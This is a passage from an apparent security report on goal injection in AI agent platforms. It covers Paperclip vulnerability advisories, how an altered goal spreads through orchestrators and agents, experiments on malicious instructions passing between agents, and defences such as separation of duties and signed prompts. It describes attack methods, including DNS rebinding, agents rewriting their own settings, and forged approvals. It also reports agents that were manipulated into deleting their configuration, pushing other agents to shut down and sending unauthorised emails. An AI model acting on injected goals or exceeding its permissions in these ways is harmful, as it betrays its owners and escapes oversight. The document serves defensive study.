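GCVE's *GHSA-47WQ-CJ9Q-WPMP* (2026) describes another missing check, found within a week when pwnkit, an AI-assisted security scanner, looked for variants of the import flaw in a version that already had a fix for it. The code that issued keys to agents checked that the requester was a board user, but not that they belonged to the agent's company. Someone with a new account and no company could get a key for any agent whose identifier they knew. The server tied that key to the victim's company, so every later check on company membership passed. The code for waking an agent, 12 lines further down in the same file, already had the correct check.

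GitLab's *GHSA-3xx2-mqjm-hg9x* (2026) describes how a legitimate member of one company could exploit the same mistake to get into another. GitLab's *GHSA-47wq-cj9q-wpmp* (2026) gives it a severity of 9.9. The flaw removed the "complete data isolation" that Paperclip promises between companies on one server.

The original advisory lists 2026.410.0 as the version that fixed the import flaw, while Layani names 2026.416.0. The difference hardly matters to an operator, because 2026.410.0 still issued keys to strangers and only 2026.416.0 fixed that.

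#### Routes without checks, and trust in local requests

Layani also found several routes in multi-user mode that lacked proper checks. They exposed the server's version and settings, the instructions that Paperclip gives agents for using its API, and, if the attacker knew a run's identifier, the tasks connected with that run. The design failed open because the server let requests from unknown people continue under a "no actor" identity, so a route was open to everybody unless its developer included a line to reject them.

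Paperclip's local mode trusted every request from the same computer. Layani's attack exploited this with DNS rebinding, in which a web address first leads to the attacker's server and later to the victim's own machine. The browser treats both as the same website, so code from the attacker's page can send requests to the local program. The victim only had to open the page. Paperclip could have detected these requests because they named an unfamiliar website as their destination, but it didn't check. The flaw received a severity score of 9.6. Paperclip now checks the destination name and restricts which adapters some imports can use.

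#### Agents that could edit their own settings

OSV's *CVE-2026-41208* (2026) describes a flaw that an attacker could exploit with an agent's key. An agent could update its own adapter settings, including a command that the server later ran to prepare the agent's workspace. A compromised agent could therefore run commands on the server. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, lists the severity as 8.8.

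A related flaw concerns goals more directly. One adapter setting gave the location of the agent's instructions file. GitLab explains that the server read whatever file this setting named, wherever it was, and treats this as a way to read private files. But an agent that could write a file somewhere on the server might also have been able to point the setting at that file and so choose its own standing instructions. GitLab doesn't report anyone trying this.

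#### Approvals from the wrong person

The last group of flaws weakened the board's control. According to the original advisory, someone with a self-approved board key could approve or reject requests in any company and cancel any company's runs. GitLab's *GHSA-p7mm-r948-4q3q* (2026) adds that the software let the person making a decision supply the name recorded for it, so one board user could approve something and have the log show that another had done it. Paperclip advertises an audit log that nobody can edit, but that is little help if an entry was false when written.

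### What the same access allows for goals and tasks

Layani's two most serious demonstrations ran commands on a server or a developer's computer without planting a goal. The adapter in these attacks just starts a command, so the imported "agent" didn't need a language model. The demonstrations are good evidence that strangers could get past Paperclip's access controls, but they don't show whether its agents would have followed a new goal.

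One can still infer from the advisories and Paperclip's documentation what an attacker could probably have done with each kind of access.

| Access | Likely effect on goals and tasks | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Importing a new company | A new team of agents with the attacker's mission | Existing companies keep their own goals |
| A key for another company's agent | New tasks for that agent's colleagues, in its name | An agent's documented permissions don't include editing company goals |
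| Deciding another company's approvals | Approval of a plan or hire that the owner never saw | Someone has to propose it first |
| Administrator rights in local mode | Changes to any goal through the management API | The victim has to open the attacker's page while Paperclip is running |
| Commands on the server | Changes to any goal in the database | Few, since the server can write to its own data |

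An attacker who can run commands on the server might not bother changing the agents' goals, since copying the stored passwords and leaving would often be quicker. Changing a goal becomes more attractive if the attacker wants the agents to keep working for weeks, or if only the agents can use the useful credentials. It also avoids running an unusual program on the server that a security team might notice.

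The agent keys are the most interesting case for goal injection because they would let an attacker redirect agents without running a command. According to Paperclip, an agent's key lets it read about its company, update its own tasks, and create tasks and comments to delegate work. An attacker with the chief executive agent's key could therefore assign tasks to the managers below that agent. The tasks would wake the managers and appear to come from their usual boss through the usual system. The log would correctly record that the tasks were created with the chief executive's key, but not that an attacker was using it.

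A change to the company's goal would reach further, although more slowly. Paperclip documents a command for updating goals through its API. Suppose a company has 120 open tasks. Thirty have their own goals, 50 take a goal from their project, and the remaining 40 have neither and use the company's default. One edit to that default changes the goal of

120 − 30 − 50 = 40 tasks.

The other 80 keep their narrower goals. But if those goals sit below the company's goal, their agents will also see the new text as the reason for their work. As the old tasks finish, the chief executive agent will plan new ones from the altered goal, so more of the company's work will depend on it.

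Paperclip has a safeguard that could interrupt this. The chief executive submits its strategy to the board, and according to Paperclip's advice, the most common reason a company isn't creating tasks is that its strategy is waiting for approval. An owner who read a new plan based on a changed goal might well ask where it came from. The safeguard depends on a person reading the plan and on nobody else being able to approve it. Before the fixes, any stranger with a board key could approve it.

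### Has anyone exploited Paperclip?

One write can probably redirect a whole team of agents, but the public evidence is thin and doesn't mention goals. When the import flaw became public in April 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded only a proof of concept, meaning that someone had shown the attack could work. Rapid7's *Weekly Metasploit Update* (2026) announced in June that Metasploit, a widely used toolkit for testing security, could now carry out the whole attack, so attackers needed very little skill from then on.

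The strongest evidence of exploitation is an entry dated 17 August 2026 from the European Union's cybersecurity agency (ENISA) and the EU's network of national response teams. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) reproduces it. The entry marks the flaw as exploited, with 75% confidence, based on a response team's report of "successful exploitation". It lists the type of exploitation as unknown and doesn't name a victim or an attacker.

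Other sources neither confirm nor rule this out. Recorded Future's *August 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026) lists 70 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited or prepared to exploit that month, and the Paperclip flaw is not among them. But Recorded Future, a security company, can only list attacks it knows about, so it could easily have missed a few break-ins at small companies. An SC Media article has "exploited" in its headline, but the text describes only what Layani's team found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* also describes research.

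Attackers are interested in this type of software. Recorded Future's list includes flaws in Langflow and n8n, two tools for building AI workflows. It also describes an attacker who used an AI agent to try one of the Langflow flaws against 84 installations, without success. So it would not be surprising if someone had attacked Paperclip too. But an attacker who got in could have stolen data, used the server for something else or changed a company's mission, and nothing published so far indicates which.

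### How a goal travels

After an attacker changes a goal, the new goal can reach other agents through shared configuration, delegation, messages or shared memory. These routes differ in how many agents have to cooperate.

One write to shared configuration can redirect a whole team without any cooperation between the agents. If ten agents load their instructions from the same record, all ten receive the attacker's text on their next run. Paperclip's default company goal works partly this way, because the server selects it for every task that lacks a more specific goal.

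An orchestrator turns the altered goal into tasks for other agents, which usually removes the original wording. An orchestrator whose goal is to "favour supplier B" might assign one agent a comparison of delivery times, another a list of supplier A's late deliveries, and a third a draft contract. Each task looks ordinary, so an agent that would have objected to the whole plan may not object to its own part. The tasks also carry the orchestrator's authority. Under Anthropic's rules, an orchestrator can count as the operator for the agents below it, so a model that ignores instructions in emails may still follow the orchestrator's.

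Paperclip attaches the higher goals to each task, so a worker that can see the company's mission has some chance of noticing that its task doesn't fit. The refund desk's payments agent never had that chance. But if the attacker changed the mission itself, the task will fit it.

Messages between colleagues carry less authority than a manager's instructions. Neither agent is in charge of the other, so the receiving agent has to decide whether to act. In practice the difference can be small, because many agents share a task list or chat where a manager's instruction and a colleague's suggestion look much alike.

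An agent working towards the altered goal may write a note in shared memory, such as "we now use supplier B for all urgent orders", and another agent may find it weeks later. Restoring the original goal stops new damage at the source, but the note and any tasks the orchestrator has already created remain, so the rest of the team may keep acting on the altered goal.

A simple calculation shows how much the structure matters. Suppose a chief executive agent has three managers, and each manager has four workers, which makes 15 agents below the top. An attacker changes the chief executive's goal. If each agent accepts and passes on the altered objective with probability q, independently of the others, the expected number of redirected agents below the chief executive is

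3q + 12q².

This is about 12.4 of the 15 at q = 0.9 and about 2 at q = 0.3. If all 16 agents instead load the altered text from a shared record, it reaches all of them, and q affects only whether they obey. Assuming that the agents decide independently is unrealistic, because a company often uses the same model for many of its agents. If one manager accepts a strange task, the other two probably will too, so the task is more likely to reach nearly all of the agents or almost none.

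### Experiments on spread between agents

Nobody seems to have measured q for a goal that an attacker changed through an administrative interface. The available experiments start with a malicious message or document, which at least one agent has to accept before it can go further.

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, studied how such content can take over an orchestrator. They placed it in web pages and files that an agent would read during an ordinary task. The agent reported what it had found, and the report misled the orchestrator into calling another agent that could run code. With agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attacks from web pages caused the system to run malicious code in 58% to 90% of trials, depending on the orchestrator. Some combinations of model and orchestrator ran the malicious code in every trial.

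Their most important finding for goal injection is that these attacks could work even when the individual agents resisted prompt injection and refused harmful actions. The agent that read the page only had to describe it, and the agent that ran the code was following the orchestrator. So a company can't show that its team is safe by testing each agent separately. The same should be true when the orchestrator's instructions come from a rewritten goal. That attack is easier, because the attacker doesn't have to mislead the orchestrator through another agent's report.

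*Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Kniejski, Sondej and colleagues, 2025) simulated a chemical laboratory in which agents worked together on research and an attacker compromised one of them. Malicious instructions then spread from agent to agent over several steps. The researchers tested two defences, each in two versions. They either gave agents a general safety instruction or "vaccinated" them with false memories of having handled a malicious message safely. The defences reduced the spread but also tended to make the agents less willing to cooperate on legitimate work.

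That trade-off would probably be worse for an altered goal. An agent can learn to question another agent that suddenly asks for something dangerous, but a worker agent exists to carry out the orchestrator's tasks. A worker that questioned many of them would be of little use, and it would have no better grounds for questioning the attacker's tasks than the owner's. Signed handoffs between agents could show which agent issued a task, but an orchestrator with an altered goal would still produce genuine signatures.

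It would help to know whether every step in such a spread is equally difficult. Suppose, as a hypothetical case, that an injected instruction passes from one agent to another in 30% of attempts. If a cascade needed two independent steps of this kind, it would succeed in only

0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

of attempts. If the cascade instead succeeded nearly 30% of the time, that would suggest that once one agent had accepted the instruction, the next usually did too. Triedman and colleagues' results make the second pattern seem more likely, since agents that resisted injection individually still acted on what came from inside the team.

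If getting the first agent to accept the instruction is the difficult part, an administrative write skips it. The later steps, in which one agent passes text to another, are much the same in both attacks, so the experiments are more informative about these. The experiments may underestimate how far a subtle change spreads, because an attack had to produce something visibly harmful to count as a success, whereas an order to prefer one supplier gives the other agents little reason to refuse. However, the oldest results come from models that developers have since replaced, and newer models may be more careful about what they accept from other agents.

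### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler, Yen and colleagues, 2026) provides less controlled but more realistic evidence. The researchers set up agents with OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that Paperclip can also manage. They gave the agents email accounts, persistent memory, files, the ability to run commands, and access to Discord, a group chat service. Twenty AI researchers interacted with the agents for two weeks, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The paper describes eleven cases and doesn't estimate how often each failure would occur.

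In one case, an attacker changed their Discord display name to match an agent's owner's. In the channel where they had already been talking, the agent noticed that the account's user ID was different and refused to cooperate. The attacker then opened a new private channel under the same name. There the agent accepted them as its owner and followed instructions to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

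This was an authentication failure in the model rather than in a login page. The agent had to identify its owner from the information in a conversation, and it got this right in one channel and wrong in another. Discord gives every account a fixed ID, so ordinary software could have compared the sender's ID with the owner's in both channels before the agent saw the message. The attack started with a chat message, which makes it a form of prompt injection under the definition used here. It ended with changes to the agent's stored configuration, much as if the attacker had reached a settings page.

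In another case, a researcher who was not the agent's owner persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. The agent's memory held a link to the text, which was in a GitHub file that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added "holidays" to the file, each with instructions for what agents should do that day. The agent treated these additions as rules. It tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and sent emails that its owner had not authorised.

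The agent also shared the link with another agent without being asked. This made the outsider's document shared configuration for both agents, so any later edit could have reached them without the researcher having to contact either one.

This case is hard to classify as goal injection through an administrative interface, because the researcher was entitled to edit their own file. No check restricted what the agent could adopt as a rule. The agent's owner had no settings page that listed the constitution, and the official instructions would have looked unchanged. To find the edit, the owner would have had to read the agent's memory, follow the link and compare the document with an earlier version. The same problem could arise in a company whose agents take their working rules from a shared wiki or folder. Anyone who can edit one of those pages may be able to direct every agent that reads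 it, even if the company has carefully restricted access to the agents' dashboard.

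## Which access controls would block the write?

Most of the flaws described so far have ordinary fixes. A request to change an agent's goal goes through the same checks as a request to change a delivery address, and these checks can stop most outsiders. A company needs further controls for staff who already have access and for agents that can edit themselves.

### Checks that suit any web application

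If strangers can create accounts, a successful login shows only that someone has registered. Paperclip kept open registration after it fixed the import flaw, and Layani advises operators to configure registration according to how exposed they want the server to be. For a server used only by one company's staff, that means allowing accounts only by invitation.

Authentication should cover every route a request could take to a stored goal, including routes that seem unrelated to goals, such as Lilli's search function. A password alone is weak protection for an account that can edit agents. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a guide to threats and defences, recommends multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for "high-privilege AI accounts". This would have stopped the refund desk's intruder, who had only the shop manager's password. An intruder who had stolen the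 cookie from a logged-in browser could still change the goal, unless the dashboard asked for a new code before saving it.

A server should also refuse any request that no rule explicitly allows. Paperclip's server instead left each route to do its own checking. Layani recommends denial by default, with a short list of public exceptions. This makes a developer's mistake much easier to notice, because forgetting a rule blocks everyone from the route and a colleague soon reports it. When checks are optional, a forgotten check leaves the route open to everyone, so nobody complains.

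Two requests with the same effect should need the same permission. Paperclip fixed its import flaw by running one shared check on both the import and the preview before it, and its developers added automated tests for the affected routes. Developers of other dashboards could start by listing everything that changes what an agent loads: the edit form, the management API, imports, templates, copies of existing agents, schedules, and the command that restores an earlier version. Restoring is easy to overlook because somebody once approved the text. If the shop had allowed £500 refunds during a product recall, an intruder could restore that version of the instructions without writing anything new.

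When several companies share a server, it must also check that a user's permission covers the workspace containing the record. PraisonAI's platform did not check this for agents. A safer design searches by agent identifier and workspace together, so that a search for an agent from another workspace returns nothing.

The server should repeat its access checks on every request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance by six government agencies from five countries, gives the example of an invented company whose support agent receives broad access at start-up and keeps it without further checks. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can then use account-management functions that should have required a new check each time.

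Another check is whether the logged-in person meant to send the request. The usual protection against cross-site request forgery is a random value that the server puts in its page and requires with every change. Another website can't read the value, so its forged requests fail. This probably would not have stopped AgentForger, because OpenAI's own page submitted the text from the link and could have supplied the correct value. The page needed a confirmation step, such as a button for the employee to press.

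Programs that run on a developer's own computer should check the website name in each browser request, as Paperclip's local mode now does. Requiring a login would probably also have stopped Layani's attack, because a browser sends a login cookie only to the website name that set it, and the malicious page used a different name.

### Treating an edit as a software release

OWASP recommends version control and peer review for stored prompts, "just as for code". Under this arrangement, a staff member proposes new goal text, automated tests run the agent on sample cases, a colleague reviews the changes, and a release program deploys the approved version. Only the release program can write to the location where agents load their goals from.

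That last restriction would have mattered at McKinsey. According to CodeWall, the search function's database permissions extended to Lilli's prompts. If the function had used a database account that could write only to the search history, the coding mistake would still have been serious, but an attacker couldn't have used it to rewrite a prompt. A company can go further and ship its prompts as read-only files with the rest of the program. Products such as Dialogflow CX can't do this for their customers' agents, because customers pay to be able to edit those prompts. These products can still keep goals in a separate table, use a separate account to write to it, and save each edit as a new permanent version.

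Reviewing every edit takes a lot of work, so AWS's *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* sorts changes into three tiers. Minor wording and logging changes need only automated tests. New tool connections, structural changes to a prompt and adjustments to the model's settings also need a colleague's review. Greater autonomy, new categories of tool, a different model and changes to guardrails need approval from several people, including a technical lead and a business owner.

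The lowest tier is for edits that "can't materially alter agent behavior", but even a small edit can do so. Changing the refund limit from £50 to £500 adds one character, so a system that sorted edits by how many words had changed would release the intruder's version without showing it to anyone. The automated tests could still catch the change if they included a claim between the two limits. For example, a £100 refund would go to the supervisor under the old goal and straight to the customer under the new one. A planted exception for one named customer would be harder to catch, since nobody would have written a test for that name.

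The shop could also store the limit outside the prose, as a separate number that only the finance manager can change. Software can reliably detect a change to a number, but not whether a rewritten sentence changes what the agent will do. Amounts, recipients, working hours and lists of approved suppliers can all be stored separately in this way. A company can't reduce the whole goal to such values, so a person will always need to read some of the wording.

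Saved versions also make recovery quicker. AWS recommends testing every quarter whether staff can restore an earlier version, because some teams discover only during an incident that the procedure doesn't work. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency recommends kill switches and a way to restore the last known safe state. Staff would still have to search separately for tasks and memory entries left over from the altered version.

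### Who may change what

Many products let anyone who can edit an agent change everything about it. Rogue Agent, the flaw that Varonis found in Dialogflow CX, shows why this is risky. eWeek's *Google Dialogflow CX Flaw Shows AI Chatbots Need Stronger Access Controls* (2026) advises companies to find out which people and service accounts can update playbooks, and to remove that right from those who don't need it. This helps, but some people still need to edit the chatbot. A copywriter, for example, should be able to change its wording but not add code, connect an app, set a schedule or switch off approvals.

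Approvals deserve the strictest treatment because they protect against mistakes in everything else. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend that designers or operators, not the agentic system, decide when an action needs human approval. OpenAI's agent builder left that decision to the agentic system, which allowed AgentForger's link to switch off approvals.

Separating the right to edit wording from the right to edit goals is much harder, because an agent's goal consists of wording. A copywriter who may change "Be polite and brief" can usually change the next sentence too. A product could put tone and goal in separate fields with separate permissions, but a sentence in the tone field, such as "Always give customers what they ask for", could still alter the refunds. The separation therefore works only to the extent that the program can get the model to prioritize the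 goal field.

Agents need the same restrictions as people. The six agencies say developers should prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges. Such a ban should also cover other agents' settings, or two agents could rewrite each other's. It should include indirect routes too, such as the Paperclip setting that specified the location of an agent's instructions file.

OWASP is more permissive about goals. It recommends "dual-agent verification", in which a second agent has to agree before an agent can modify its own goals. This may stop an obviously malicious change, but the second agent often runs on the same model and sees the same plausible text, so it may well make the same mistake. A complete ban is simpler to enforce, and few agents need to rewrite their long-term goals to do their jobs. An agent that improves its own working methods could propose changes for a person to review.

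#### A second person for goal changes

Separation of duties means that no one can complete a sensitive action alone. At the refund desk, the software would hold the 21:40 edit as a draft until someone else approved it. The next morning, a colleague would see that the limit had an extra zero and ask the manager why. The manager would say they hadn't changed it, and the shop would discover the stolen password before paying any false claims.

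An approval rule works only if the approver and the proposer are different people and the software takes both names from their logins. Paperclip met neither condition, because it let users approve their own keys and supply the name recorded for a decision. The approver should see exactly what changed between versions, and any later edit should cancel the approval. The rule must also cover new agents, restored versions and changes to the rule itself, because otherwise an intruder using the manager's account could switch it off first.

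Imported agents should also wait for review before they can run. Paperclip can now place them in a company's approval process, and imports that it classes as safe for agents can't use the adapters that run commands or contact outside web services. But the stranger in Layani's attack had access to the newly imported company, so approval by one of its members might have been worthless. Someone responsible for the whole server would have had to decide whether the agents could run.

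In AgentForger, the preview ran the new agent on the employee's real email account, so requiring approval before publication could have come too late for the first run. A preview should use invented data or a test account until somebody has approved the agent. The six agencies likewise recommend testing agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment where their actions have no real effects, before deployment.

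### Limits that hold whatever the goal says

Narrow tool permissions don't block the write, but they limit what it can achieve. The refund tool's £50 ceiling would have stopped all the overpayments in the earlier example. An attacker who knew about it could change the goal differently, for instance by telling the orchestrator to skip the order check on claims of £50 or less. With 100 false claims a day at £50 each, the shop would lose

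100 × £50 = £5,000,

which is more than twice the £2,400 it lost to the raised limit. The tool therefore also needs a daily total. Suppose the shop normally pays 240 refunds averaging £30, or £7,200 a day, and sets the total at £8,000. If the honest claims arrive first, £800 remains for the attacker. If the false claims arrive first, the attacker could still take £5,000 that day, but the tool would then refuse many honest customers, whose complaints would alert the staff. The tool could prevent most of this by checking for itself that each refund matches a real order that the shop hasn't already refunded.

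The six agencies recommend dividing agents into roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries between them. The refund desk already had such a division, but it gave no protection because the payments agent paid whatever the orchestrator approved. Separate roles help only if the agent or tool that acts has its own limits.

The same guidance also advises, much more broadly, that organisations use agentic AI only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out any agent that pays refunds, along with much of what companies now use agents for. It would also be the most effective limit on goal injection, because attackers have little reason to redirect an agent that can do little harm.

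### The documented cases

Nobody appears to have repeated the published attacks with each of these controls in place, so most of the entries below are inferences from how the attacks worked. "Outsiders only" means the control would have stopped a stranger but not someone with a legitimate account. "Separate rights" covers rights held by people, agents and database accounts.

| Case | Closed registration and login | Consistent permission and tenant checks | Forged-request and host checks | Separate rights | Second approver |
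|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lilli: prompts within reach of a search function | Outsiders only | No | No | Yes | No |
| Dialogflow CX: code in a shared environment | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |
| AgentForger: an agent built from a link | No | No | Only with a confirmation step | Partly | Partly |
| Grok: an unauthorised prompt change | Unlikely | Unknown | Unlikely | Unknown | Probably |
| Paperclip: a stranger imports a company | Outsiders only | Yes | No | Partly | Only if outside the new company |
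| Paperclip: keys for other companies' agents | Outsiders only | Yes | No | No | No |
| Paperclip: a web page reaches local mode | Probably | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paperclip: an agent edits its own settings | No | No | No | Yes | Probably |

No control in the table would have stopped every attack. Requiring a second approver would not have protected Lilli if the dashboard enforced that rule, because the attacker could write directly to the database. It would have helped with Dialogflow CX only if the approver had read the code block and recognised what it did. For Grok, it would have helped only if the software had enforced xAI's existing review process. Nobody outside xAI knows how someone got round that process, so outsiders can't fill in the Grok row with much confidence.

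The table understates the value of logins because, in every case where a login would have helped, another control would also have worked. Those other controls often depend on authentication. A permission check requires knowing who is making the request, and a second approval requires proof that the approver is a different person. Without authentication, a company would lose most of the benefit of the other controls.

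The table has no column for narrow tools because they would leave the attacker's text in place. They would have reduced the damage in AgentForger if, for example, the email tool could not send files to addresses outside the company. They would have made little difference to Grok because the harm came from its public replies, and writing those was the bot's purpose.

### What the official advice rests on

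The evidence is strongest for ordinary web controls. The Paperclip flaws show attacks succeeding where a specific check was missing. Because a permission check either accepts or rejects a request, developers can test the repaired route by sending the same request again. This evidence is unusually direct for security advice, but it shows only that the check stops the known attack, not that the rest of the program is secure.

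The advice specific to agents depends much more on judgement. The six agencies' guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, uses invented scenarios as its worked examples, and the agencies don't report how often any recommended practice has prevented an attack. They write that many ways of evaluating agent security are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which makes it nearly impossible to validate a system's security reliably. Their recommendations for agents' privileges mostly extend established principles, such as giving each account only the access it needs. Those principles probably carry over well, since a stolen agent key works much like any other stolen key.

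OWASP's *Agentic AI* has a different gap, because it deliberately leaves general software threats to the organisation's other guides. In its office assistant example, both illustrations of goal manipulation begin with a malicious email. A developer who read only this guide could prepare for prompt injection but forget to protect the import function.

OWASP's separate top-ten list has a similar emphasis. Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that its entries respond to real incidents, and the incident they give for goal hijacking is a prompt injection. LatticeFlow AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, describes the same entry by listing prompt injection, deceptive tool outputs, malicious files, forged messages between agents and poisoned data, but not edits made through a settings page.

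NIST hasn't finished guidance that would settle which access controls would block the write. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* describes a NIST project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. (The name follows a September 2026 executive order requiring US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".) NIST plans separate versions for single agents and for teams of agents, but the only draft it lists, an annotated outline, concerns predictive AI.

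A second NIST project covers how to identify agents and control what they may do. In a concept paper open for comment until April 2026, NIST (2026) asked organisations which standards they already use and what new problems agents create. NCCoE, the NIST centre running the project, offers a summary of the replies on its page *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, but still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments". For now, a company that wants detailed official guidance on changes to agents' goals will have to piece it together from general security standards and the newer advice.

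### Delay, fatigue and the lone insider

Suppose the shop's staff save 60 edits a month and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing all of them would take ten hours. If 48 are small wording changes that need only automated tests, reviewing the other 12 would take two hours. That difference is large enough that most companies will want some kind of tier system, even though it gives an attacker a reason to make a harmful edit look small.

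The delay before a review can be a bigger problem than the work of reviewing. If a chatbot is giving customers a wrong price on a Saturday, the shop can't wait until Monday for an approver. AWS warns that people bypass heavy approval processes in emergencies, and that requiring a signature for every change encourages this. It suggests that when an approver doesn't respond, the system should pass a higher-risk change to a substitute and may approve a low-risk one automatically. An intruder could exploit automatic approval by saving a seemingly minor edit on a Friday evening. A safer emergency procedure would let one person switch the agent off or restore a previous version, but not write a new goal. It would also need to limit how far back that person can go, because some old versions, like the one from the product recall, shouldn't be restored.

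A reviewer who has approved 40 harmless edits in a row is also likely to read the next one less carefully. OWASP recommends automating low-risk approvals, limiting how many requests reviewers receive, sharing the work among them and giving them short explanations of what they are deciding. If the agent writes those explanations and its goal has been altered, it could describe its proposal misleadingly. Showing the reviewer the old and new text side by side avoids that problem.

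An authorised insider is the hardest case for access control, because the software is supposed to let them in. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners give the example of an insider who asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up" the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do both, so it deletes the logs. Checking the insider's own permissions would have blocked the deletion, because they were outside the privileged IT group, but the same check would not have stopped an IT administrator whose job included managing those logs.

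Someone whose job is to edit the refund agent's goal can save a harmful one without breaking any rule, unless the software requires a second person to approve the change. Even then, two colleagues can collude, or one person may control two accounts. A database administrator may be able to bypass the approval system by writing the goal directly to the database.

A shop with only one manager has no second person to ask, but it could set a daily refund limit with its payment provider, whose system has a different login. The manager could still raise that limit, but an intruder with only the dashboard password could not.

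## Can signatures show that a goal is authentic?

Access controls protect the routes to a stored goal. An attacker who finds an unprotected route, such as the one through Lilli's search function, may be able to leave text in the database that looks exactly like the owner's. If the owner signs the goal cryptographically, the program can check the text against the signature each time it loads the goal, however the text got there.

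### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short value of fixed length, called its hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. But anyone can compute a hash, so an attacker who can edit both a goal and its stored hash can make them match again. A digital signature prevents this because the owner uses a private key to compute it from the text's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but creating one requires the private key. HMAC, a simpler method, uses the same secret key to create and check values, so anyone who can check a value can also forge one.

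A plain hash is enough if the attacker can't reach the reference copy. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) describes software that records a hash of each agent's approved system prompt during set-up. Just before calling the model, the software checks the current prompt against that hash and refuses to run the agent if they don't match. The paper argues that a signature would add nothing here, because no separate, untrusted party produces the hash. The design has run only in a simulation, which checked the prompt once, when a request first arrived. It would therefore miss a change made while the request was in progress.

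### What the owner signs and what the program checks

An authenticated prompt is an instruction that carries a signature. For the refund desk, the shop might sign a record with these fields:

| Signed field | Example | What an attacker could do if it were unsigned |
|---|---|---|
| Goal text | "Approve refunds of up to £50…" | Rewrite the goal |
| Agent | Refund orchestrator | Copy in a goal that the owner signed for another agent |
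| Version number | 7 | Relabel an old goal as the newest |
| Permissions | Look up orders, request refunds | Give the agent more tools without touching the goal |
| Expiry date | 31 December | Keep using a temporary goal |

Ordinary software has to check the signature before it puts the goal in the prompt. If the check fails, the program should refuse to start the agent and alert someone. The program also needs a trustworthy copy of the owner's public key. If that key is in the same database as the goal, an attacker can replace it with their own and sign any goal they like.

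The check would be much weaker if it were left to the model. In *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested FATH, an earlier defence that has the model sort authorised and unauthorised content into separately tagged parts of its answer. They attacked it by instructing the model to put a false answer in the authorised part even if it had detected the injection. This worked 54% of the time against GPT-5-Chat on question-answering tasks.

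### Prompts that can only add restrictions

An agent turns its goal into smaller instructions, and those need protection too. Rajagopalan and Rao (2026), in *Protecting Context and Prompts*, define an authenticated prompt as

P = (text, id, parent, policy, σ),

where the signature is

σ = Sign(H(text ‖ id ‖ parent ‖ policy ‖ metadata), K_agent).

Here H is a hash function, ‖ means "joined to", and K_agent is the agent's private key. The parent is the prompt the agent derived this one from. Each derived prompt also carries the text and signature of the root prompt, which started the work. A program can use this lineage to trace an instruction to its origin.

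The policy lists allowed resources A, denied resources D and constraints C, such as read-only access. When an agent derives a prompt, the software combines the parent's policy with those of the tool and the organisation:

A_child = A_parent ∩ A_tool ∩ A_org

D_child = D_parent ∪ D_tool ∪ D_org

C_child = the strictest of C_parent, C_tool and C_org.

The new prompt therefore allows only what all three policies allow, and denies anything that any of them denies. Rajagopalan and Rao prove four theorems from these rules: permissions never grow along a chain of prompts, a denied resource stays denied, the chain can't exceed a fixed length, and no sequence of tool calls can reach a resource that the root denies. The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the rules.

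When an agent calls a tool, the program looks up the caller's public key in a registry and verifies the signature on the call. It then combines the three policies again and denies the call if the signature is invalid or the policies don't allow the resource.

At the refund desk, suppose the root policy limits refunds to £50, the tool's to £200 and the company's to £1,000. The orchestrator's instruction to the payments agent then has a limit of £50, even if a malicious ticket has persuaded the orchestrator to ask for £480. If an attacker raises the root's limit to £500, the new limit is

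min(£500, £200, £1,000) = £200.

The rule caps the damage at the lowest limit the attacker couldn't change. It does nothing if the £50 limit appears only in the wording of the goal.

Rajagopalan and Rao's design doesn't directly protect a stored goal. The agent signs the root prompt with its own key when a user starts a task, so an agent that had already loaded an altered goal would produce valid signatures. To catch the alteration, the owner would have to sign the goal when saving it. The design can also include a model that scores how far each derived prompt has drifted from the root, but that wouldn't help if the attacker had written the root.

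Rajagopalan and Rao claim to detect 100% of attacks in six categories with no false alarms, but they don't name the model or the dataset, or say how many attacks they tried, so the figure is nearly useless as evidence about live agents. Their theorems don't depend on that figure, but the theorems concern permissions, and the two acknowledge that a badly written policy means "garbage in, garbage out". *Authenticated Workflows* (2026), a related proposal that covers prompts, tools, data and context, promises "complete violation detection". By its definition, a harmful goal would not be a violation if it had a valid signature and the policy allowed it.

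### A gate in front of every action

Weng and colleagues have a member of staff sign the steps of a job in advance. The person prepares a worksheet in which each step is a template that specifies a tool, some fixed values, and rules for any values the agent may fill in. Software then links the steps, starting from the last. If Tᵢ is the template for step i, its block is

Bᵢ = Tᵢ ‖ H(Bᵢ₊₁),

so each block contains the hash of the next one. The last block ends in zeros. The person signs only the hash of the first block and the number of blocks, k:

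σ = Sign(sk, H(B₁) ‖ k),

where sk is their private key. Changing any later step changes every hash before it, so one signature protects the whole worksheet.

When the job runs, the software verifies the signature and then releases one step at a time. The model can propose any action a, but the gate lets it through only if

Verify(head) = 1, Verify(Tᵢ) = 1 and Satisfy(Tᵢ, a) = 1.

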